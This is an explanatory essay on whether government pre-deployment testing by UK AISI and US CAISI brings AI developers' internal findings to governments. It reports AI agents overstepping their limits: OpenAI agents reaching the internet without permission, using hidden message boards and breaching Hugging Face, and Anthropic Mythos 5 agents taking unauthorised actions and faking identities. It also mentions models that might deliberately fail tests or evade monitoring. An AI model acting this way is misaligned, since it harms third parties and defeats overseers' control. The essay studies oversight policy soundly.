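# Government Pre-Deployment Testing as a Channel for AI Developers' Internal Findings

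## Who tests AI models for governments, and how a test runs

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. The two best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both depend mostly on voluntary agreements with developers.

Governments began testing AI models in 2023, when most testing of the most advanced models happened inside the companies that made them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) pointed out that nobody outside those companies could verify the results. The department expected better tests to "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". A developer's own staff work with a new model first, so they are usually the first to notice a dangerous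 ability or unintended behaviour. How early the government is warned therefore depends a good deal on what the developer shares with the testers, and when.

### Frontier models and the terms around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program and answer questions across many fields. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most are based in the United States or China, so the British institute mainly tests foreign models.

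Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, or add a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. A model may be capable of giving detailed answers about nerve agents and still be hard to misuse, so testers look at abilities and safeguards separately.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, sometimes called a model card, that reports its own tests and sometimes those of outsiders. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's 2026 card for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that AISI found.

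Internal use, or internal deployment, means a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as coding and AI research. It can begin well before release, and a company may never sell a model it uses internally. A test shortly before launch can therefore come long after the company's engineers started using the model.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. According to its founding paper, the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

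The same paper gave the institute three functions: testing advanced models, doing safety research and helping information move between companies, governments and the public. The department wrote that developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with government. It suggested that the institute might support a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety. Ministers thus saw testing and disclosure as separate jobs from the beginning, and they made disclosure voluntary.

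On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and a new team on criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, but the announcement ruled out work on bias, and the 2023 testing priorities had included biased outputs and discrimination.

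AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the Prime Minister broke up that department in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The move seems to have taken effect, since the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September. Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, had until then been the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

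Before the move, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October.

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe it as relying on developers' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety.

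Whether this will change is uncertain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October the government had tabled a clause to a cyber security bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies, wherever they are, and test their systems. Yet in early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that if Britain legislated alone it could lose access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a discretionary power to inspect is weaker than a duty on every developer to submit every model.

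### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By then it also had an agreement with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which has described several tests that the two ran jointly.

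The Trump administration reorganised the institute in 2025 and renamed it CAISI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That name was already in use when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on 12 October. CAISI remains the more familiar abbreviation.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its officials have lately had to report informally to the White House.

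CAISI is much smaller than AISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, "about one-eighth" of AISI's. Transformer wrote that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The budget comparisons differ mainly because the Associated Press counted only CAISI's yearly funding from Congress. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years, for a total of about $15 million in 2026.

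In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million budget is about $89 million, which is nearly nine times $10 million and just under six times $15 million. These comparisons don't include the new British funding.

In mid-2026, CAISI had no legal power over developers. Transformer found that nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to the centre. Its tasks include managing the voluntary agreements, testing foreign models and coordinating other agencies on AI risks, but Congress had not written any of them into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in late June, would do so and raise the centre's funding to $20 million.

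### Similar bodies elsewhere

By November 2024 AISI counted ten equivalents in an international network. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's agreement, under the EU's AI Act. Japan, Singapore and Australia have institutes more like AISI, which agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with the Australian institute. Regular testing of unreleased models is well documented for AISI and CAISI, but not for these other four bodies.

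### An ordinary test, step by step

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its method in some detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote during the institute's first year. They called their approach a pilot and a work in progress, so practice in 2026 will differ in places, but the order of events is still a useful guide.

A test starts when a company preparing a release offers AISI access to a version of the model, on terms the two have agreed. AISI does not try to test every model. In its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it identified them roughly by the amount of computing power used to train them. Staff acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

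The testers then decide what to look for by working backwards from a possible harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, to the abilities a model would need to help with it. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, they write their questions as an inexperienced person would, perhaps borrowing from recorded conversations.

The tests usually cover much the same subjects. Cyber tests measure how much a model can help someone break into computer systems, or how far it can get on its own. Chemical and biological tests measure how much it can help with weapons, and government testers have an advantage because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. In safeguard tests, staff try to get past the model's protections. Autonomy tests examine whether a model can carry out long tasks with little human help, including doing AI research or copying itself.

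AISI has since added alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as intended, and control, meaning how people can keep a model in check even if it is somewhat misaligned. The founding paper mentioned models that deceive their operators, but alignment was not among the first year's testing priorities. Alignment tests differ from cyber tests because they concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do when asked, and a tendency may not appear in a short trial.

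Testing then has up to three stages, and a worrying result at one stage triggers the next. In the first, automated stage, the model answers large sets of questions, and a second AI model marks the answers using guides written by experts. Staff calibrate this marking against scores from human experts. They also turn the model being tested into an agent by connecting it to software tools so that it can act over many steps. A common exercise is "capture the flag", where the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They cover a wide range of abilities cheaply, but AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

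People do more of the work in the second stage, which takes another one to two weeks. Staff adapt their methods to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards and closely read individual successes and failures.

The third stage is for models that show large jumps in ability or had troubling results in the second. Specialists question the model at length, and AISI may run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. The tasks must be harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. This work can last several weeks, so a model that caused concern at every stage would need about a month of testing, possibly much more. AISI's staff described tight timelines before release as a key challenge.

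A low score at any stage may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. To reduce this doubt, testers try different prompts, give the model extra tools, train it further on similar tasks and work around its safeguards. They also compare its results with those of human experts, novices and earlier models. Even so, the institute wrote that it was far from being able to claim that it had found the full extent of a model's abilities. It also worried that someone might one day manipulate a system so that it deliberately fails tests.

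Finally, the institute reports back to the developer. The feedback is most practical on safeguards, because the testers can describe an attack that worked and the developer can try to block it before launch. In a written answer in March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI recommends ways to reduce risks and that its tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who link to a government annual report, say dozens were found before release. In June, another minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, and that it used this access to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

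The developer decides whether to release the model. AISI does not pass or fail models, and its staff considered the science too young to certify them as safe. Some of the results may go into the system card, and AISI also informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about new abilities. However, the information it can share comes mostly from its own experiments. A developer can supply a model for testing without telling the testers what its engineers have already noticed, and the Commons committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents.

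## What it means for a warning sign to leave a company

Suppose engineers at a frontier developer notice that a new model looks for ways around its restrictions when it can't finish a task by permitted means. This is a warning sign, meaning evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, behaves against its developer's intentions or has weak safeguards. As long as only the developer's staff know about it, it is also an internal finding. Government testers may learn of it too, but people use the phrase "testing found a problem" for several different events, and in one of them no internal finding leaves the company.

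### Three meanings of "found"

When handing over a model, the developer's staff may tell the testers about worrying behaviour they have seen, and the testers then check that account. This can be the fullest kind of warning, because the staff can say when the behaviour first appeared, how often it recurs and what they have tried to do about it.

The testers may also rediscover the problem in their own experiments, without the developer mentioning it. The government then knows about the behaviour, but not that the company already knew, or for how long.

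The testers may also find something the developer missed. This is a good reason to have outside testers, but the developer had no internal finding to pass on. The information goes from the testers to the developer.

Official statements rarely separate these cases. In a March answer recorded in Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan said that companies had dealt with the vulnerabilities found by AISI before release, but did not say how many the companies already knew about. Many were probably new to the developers, since AISI's staff devise new attacks for each model. A high count is therefore weak evidence that companies share what they know, though it is good evidence that AISI can break safeguards. An outsider would need the company's own records to tell whether it already knew about a vulnerability that AISI found.

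### Where a warning can go

A warning sign that leaves a company can reach a government, other developers or the public. A government may be able to press the developer for changes or prepare for an attack. Another developer can check its own models for the same behaviour. The public includes independent researchers, customers and any business the model might harm.

A warning is lost if neither a government nor the public learns of it, relocated if a government learns of it but the public does not, and public if the public learns of it. A warning that one developer passes privately to another has left the company, but it counts as lost here because nobody outside the industry can act on it. A warning's status can change over time, so the same warning may be lost in March, relocated in June and public in July.

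It is sometimes sensible for developers and government testers to keep a warning sign between themselves. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, so testers have reason to tell only the developer until it has fixed the weakness. But outsiders then can't judge how the government used the information, and they may not even know that a test took place. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan was asked in a written question whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested.

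### The argument in six premises

The claim that pre-deployment testing brings internal findings out of companies, and that this does some good, depends on six premises:

1. The developer submits the model for testing.
2. The developer tells the testers about the finding, or gives them enough access to find it themselves.
3. Testing reaches models in internal use, including models that the developer never releases.
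4. The testers may pass on what they learn.
5. The testers do pass it on.
6. Someone who is able to act on the warning does so.

If the first three premises hold, the developer has submitted the model, and the testers have either heard about the problem or found it. The warning has then reached a government, because the testers work for AISI or CAISI, which are government bodies. Premise 3 extends this to models that never go on sale and to the months before a planned release.

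That inference holds only if "enough access" means access with which the testers actually succeed, since even a thorough test can miss things. The claim that "a government knows" is also modest, because a tester may know something that the police, the intelligence services and the responsible minister do not. Telling them depends on premises 4 and 5.

For testing to produce a public warning, the testers must have permission to publish and must use it. Premise 4 covers permission under the law and the terms agreed with the developer. A government's own decision not to publish counts against premise 5. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2026 that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. Under such an instruction, CAISI can keep testing models and informing officials without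 telling the public anything. A developer can also publish a finding itself, for instance in a system card, but then the warning comes from the developer.

Premise 6 is about use. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that information is only as valuable as the actions it informs. They worry about reports that end up in a state agency with little authority to respond. But action doesn't always require publicity. If AISI describes an attack to a developer and the developer blocks it, the developer has acted on the warning even if the public never hears of it.

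Because all the premises have to hold at once, moderate weaknesses in each add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise held for four findings out of five, independently of the others. About half of all findings would then reach a government (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and about a third would become public (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, the premises are unlikely to be independent. A developer that submits all its models is probably also more willing to talk about them, which would raise these shares.

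### An invented case with dates

In a hypothetical case, a developer's staff notice the behaviour on day 0. Government testers get access to the model on day 120, the developer releases it on day 150, and on day 160 the testers publish a report that includes the finding. The developer uses the model for its own work throughout.

If the company tells the testers about the behaviour when it hands over the model, the government learns of it on day 120. Otherwise, the testers have to find it themselves. By AISI's first-year timings, the first two stages of a test take two to four weeks in total, so the government would learn of a behaviour confirmed at the end of the second stage between day 134 and day 148. If specialists needed another three weeks, it would learn of the behaviour between day 155 and day 169. By then the model would be on sale, and the finding might come too late for the report.

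| Who learns of it | Company tells the testers | Testers find it by the end of the second stage | Model never released or submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Government | Day 120 | Day 134 to 148 | Never |
| Other developers | Day 160 | Day 160 | Never |
| Public | Day 160 | Day 160 | Never |

Let *a* be the day on which the testers get access, *s* the time they need to learn of the problem and *p* the time from then until publication. The government learns of the problem on day *a* + *s* and the public on day *a* + *s* + *p*. Here *a* is 120, and *s* and *p* together come to 40. Even if testing and publication were instant, the public would get the warning only 40 days sooner. Three quarters of the wait passes before the testers get access, so earlier access could save far more time than faster testing. Customers use the model for ten days before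 the warning is published.

Now suppose that on day 100 the company decides to keep the model for its own research and never sell it. A test tied to release then never takes place. The finding stays inside the company, even if engineers go on using the model for years, unless the company offers access anyway or the news gets out some other way.

If the company cancels the release late, for example on day 149 after telling the testers about the warning sign on day 120, the government already knows about the sign. But the testers may have planned to publish their report with the launch. Without a launch they may never publish it, in which case only the company and the government would know about the warning sign.

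### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, a model that was never meant for release caused harm outside the company that built it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running with reduced safeguards. The other was a research prototype, which OpenAI said a week later it had never intended to release.

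OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a message board of this kind, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Responders found a more serious compromise of an internal system on 5 July, and the next day OpenAI reported a flaw in the software involved to its maker, JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

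The May observation was an internal finding by the definition used here, although it concerned earlier activity and not the breach itself. By OpenAI's own account, even the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed or see why it mattered. This is a problem for premise 2. A developer could sincerely promise to tell government testers everything it knows and still leave out the most important part, because the people who deal with the testers haven't heard about it.

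Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week, that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of state attorneys general wrote that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI determined that its own products were behind the attack.

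OpenAI's dates support that order of events. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and connected that activity to the breach. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, had asked which company identified the breach first. Hugging Face did, by several days. OpenAI's first announcement credited its own security team with discovering the activity, which is true of the 19 July alert but not of the break-in.

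How the news reached the rest of the US government is less clear. On 23 July Rozen reported for Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing, but did not give its date or source. Combs (2026) wrote the same day, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that it was not entirely clear whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal cyber security agencies. The FBI declined to tell Combs whether OpenAI had contacted the authorities. OpenAI's later account of its response mentions the affected companies, its lawyers and several outside experts, but no government body. The victim's report to law enforcement is therefore the only documented way the news reached a government before OpenAI went public.

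If 26 May is day 0, the alert that did not stop the test came on day 32 and the breach began on day 46. The public learned on day 51 that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face, and on day 56 that the system was OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described the message board at the Black Hat security conference. Information about what the company had known came out last, on day 92, when the technical report gave the dates on which staff had seen the earlier signs.

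Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said in late July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cyber security tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Meta reported a case of its own on 6 August. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one disclosure encouraged the next.

No American law clearly required OpenAI to disclose the breach. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it arguably fell outside the reporting duties in three state laws. In August a California official told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in that state's law, Mission Local reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that Congress had passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents.

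Some of the record still depends on OpenAI's own account. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three people to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Redwood Research (2026), they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. They therefore could not confirm what OpenAI's staff saw in May. They did write that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

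Legislators in the United States and Britain asked for more information. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own report, and that he sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Congressman Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its reply of 31 August was insufficient because it did not include the logs he had asked for. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent Narayan questions about the incident in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

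Government testing contributed little to any of this. AISI had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cited the results as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain long and complex cyber operations. That was a useful warning about ability, but it gave no government any information about what agents had been doing inside OpenAI since May. The prototype responsible for most of the breach was used by a small number of OpenAI staff. On 8 July, the day the agents regained access to the internet, Narayan told Parliament that AISI already received early access to OpenAI's recent core frontier models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). OpenAI could have fully complied with that arrangement without showing AISI the prototype.

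After one of its own tests went wrong in late July, AISI has since warned that harm may also come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", as Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Testing could have warned a government before the break-in only if OpenAI had told the testers what its staff had seen, or given them access to the prototype, within 46 days of the first observation. In the invented case, where the company does plan a release, the testers get the model on day 120.

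## Whether developers submit their models at all

AISI and CAISI both rely on voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse to submit a model. A developer that refuses AISI breaks no law and can launch on schedule. However, it loses AISI's free help in looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards, and it can't cite a British government test in its system card. It may also annoy ministers whose goodwill it wants for other reasons.

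Refusing the US government can have more serious consequences, even though testing there is also voluntary on paper. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's newest models after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass their safeguards, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time a US government had made such a request of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

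An executive order issued that June had promised a voluntary process for sharing models, but OpenAI's executives said the process did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* concluded that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed "all that voluntary". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that officials had also begun to decide which organisations could use the most advanced models, a choice the companies used to make. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

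### Early access before 2026

At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, developers and governments agreed on testing. In 2024 Politico reported that companies were nevertheless slow to give AISI access to new models before release.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament. Ministers gave the same figure in April 2026 and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the developers (Parallel Parliament). The figure shows that cooperation had become routine for some companies, but not how often they submitted models in time for testing before release, because it combines tests before and after release and leaves out models that AISI never received.

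British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments and breaking its commitments to transparency with its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*. Part of the dispute was about when Google had given AISI the model. The commitments were voluntary, so the lawmakers could do little except complain in public.

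Google DeepMind did give AISI its later model, Gemini 3, before release. The lawmakers' complaint may have helped, though Google could have had other reasons. Outsiders find it hard to settle such questions because the British government refuses to comment on AISI's access. In March 2026, when an MP asked about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, the government again refused, with Narayan citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

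### The US request to withhold models from AISI

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. Kelly reported this in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Anthropic had not bypassed the institute with any earlier model. Mythos 5.1 is meant for vetted users in cyber security and the life sciences, and at launch only US organisations could get it.

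That restriction does not explain why AISI did not test the model. The previous model, Mythos 5, had also gone only to selected US organisations, but AISI had tested it, as Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). AISI had not lost access to every American developer either. In the week of the Mythos launch, it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

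Ticong notes that Anthropic's new Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, a generally available version that blocks some of the work Mythos allows. AISI could presumably study Fable 5.1 after launch, as any customer could. It could not examine Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, and it had missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before anyone used the model. The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

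On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber security office, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to the 22 September releases, but neither company confirmed the link.

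The request may also explain the omission of Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House so far. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction had prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

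A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before other countries received the models. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security reason is understandable. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, American agencies will want time to fix their own software before more people can use the model. The claim about a standing policy is harder to reconcile with events, since AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release in June and tested Astra in early September. Perhaps US officials had gone first each time. A rule that they go first need not shut AISI out if the American review ends well before the launch. But if the review takes up all the time that a developer has set aside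 for outside testing, AISI won't get the model before customers do.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher, the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan and restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked, so the first accounts of the reversal relied on the Telegraph (Reuters, carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

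AISI's later work is better evidence. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, is based on its "pre-deployment testing". The models included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic had therefore given AISI the next model in the line that it had withheld in September.

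Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the report of the reversal. If Anthropic's staff had noticed something alarming in that model, testing could have alerted the US government before launch, but not the UK government. The case also shows that a developer's consent may not be enough, since AISI needed both Anthropic's consent and no objection from the White House.

### The selection problem

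A developer can also choose to keep a model from testers. Because submission is voluntary, it can look at its own test results before deciding what to submit. If its staff have found something alarming, it can delay the outside test until after launch, withhold the model, or limit testers' access, for example to a few days with an early version. Testers would then tend to see the models whose developers had found the least cause for alarm.

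This selection problem can be serious even when most models reach the testers. Suppose developers plan to release ten models, and their staff have found something alarming in two of them. The developers submit the other eight and one of those two. The government can truthfully say that it tested nine of the ten models, but half of the alarming ones went untested. The share of alarming models that were tested matters more to anyone who relies on testing for warnings, and outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing what the developers knew.

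Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 from AISI looks at first like a case of a developer avoiding a test because an earlier one embarrassed it. AISI had recently reported that agents running on Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a cyber test, and that one created fake identities to get malicious code approved. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) observed that Anthropic had neither explained AISI's exclusion nor connected it with those findings.

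But the White House's request is a more likely explanation. Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. A company trying to hide bad news would be unlikely to publish the 30% figure. Anthropic warned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour, so the improvement is weak evidence of what AISI would have found.

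Narrow access is harder to interpret. On 8 July, Charlie Maynard, a member of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, said that AISI had not been able to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee further details, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). A short test may reflect only a hurried launch, but a company with something to hide could offer the same terms and give the same excuse.

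Delaying a model can be the responsible choice. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after disappointing safety tests, which kept a model that fell short of its standards from reaching customers. But the decision also removed the launch for which governments would normally have tested the model.

In principle, refusal could serve as a warning. If a company that usually submits its models were known to have held one back, people would suspect it had something to hide, and a company with nothing to hide would submit its model to avoid that suspicion. This pressure works only if people can see who refused. The British government does not publish that information, and the public learned of AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 through the Financial Times. The White House's request then weakened the pressure further by giving companies an innocent explanation for holding a model back.

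### Why developers cooperate anyway

Narayan defended the voluntary system before the committee on 8 July, saying that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Narayan said that none of these companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. In Narayan's view, they cooperate because the government has built an institute good enough to be worth working with, and ministers should be careful about replacing an arrangement that works.

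Maynard asked whether AISI saw all the models or only some. Narayan did not know about the first generation, but said that AISI had recently evaluated "all the core frontier models" from the three companies. If that is right, few of their main releases went unevaluated up to July. But "core" could exclude models such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

There is good evidence that developers value the help. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, configurations not offered to the public, and internal security information. Ticong reports that the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. A company that knows its safeguards are weak has more to gain from expert attackers than one whose safeguards already work, so for this kind of warning sign, the incentive to submit models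 may counteract the selection problem.

The incentive is weaker when the developer can't fix the problem quickly. If staff discover a leap in hacking ability, or a tendency to deceive that survives further training, outside experts may confirm the problem without being able to fix it. Telling a government then carries a commercial risk. Other developers saw concerns about safeguards lead to an export ban on Anthropic's models, and they might reasonably worry that they would lose foreign customers if they were candid about their own models. But a company that conceals a serious problem risks a harsher response if the government finds out later.

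Reputation and goodwill also encourage developers to submit models, but a company has more than one government to please. Narayan warned the committee that Britain's ability to get models was "very tenuous", and less than eight weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it. Anthropic was probably following the White House's wishes, in which case its desire for good relations with the US government worked against British testing. Goodwill between governments then seems to have helped restore access, so the voluntary system recovered without a new law.

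### The British debate on a legal duty

Some MPs think that Britain should not depend on such arrangements. Maynard argued in July that the country was "entirely reliant on the good graces of the Americans". Narayan answered that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained models before release through a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate models, but this does not mean that it has used them to test an unreleased model. Narayan did not rule out legislation and said that the government should judge any change by whether it preserved AISI's access.

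The debate intensified after the summer's incidents. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach or whether the government was considering legal requirements. Later that month the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor its possible precursors. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

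Butcher reported that in October Narayan was preparing to say in a speech that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. In the same speech, Narayan planned to announce legal changes that would tighten the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. The government also sought the discretionary power, described earlier, to inspect AI companies. But in December Jonathan Reynolds rejected a general requirement for independent testing, so developers still have no duty to submit their models.

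A legal duty would address the selection problem, because a developer could no longer choose which models to submit after seeing its own results. It would also protect a company that wanted to cooperate from competitors that launched faster without testing. The main objection, which Reynolds has raised, is that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. Developers might delay their British launches, or do only what the law required and stop offering the early versions and internal information that they now share voluntarily.

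eWeek pointed out that if Parliament created a duty to submit models, it would have to decide whether to cover only the underlying model or also the agent built from it, with its tools, passwords and network access. Parliament would also have to decide what triggers the duty. A duty triggered by sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. A duty triggered by development would cover more, but Britain would struggle to enforce it against a company whose staff and computers are in California. Under either version, Anthropic could have faced a British law requiring it to hand over a model and a White House request not to.

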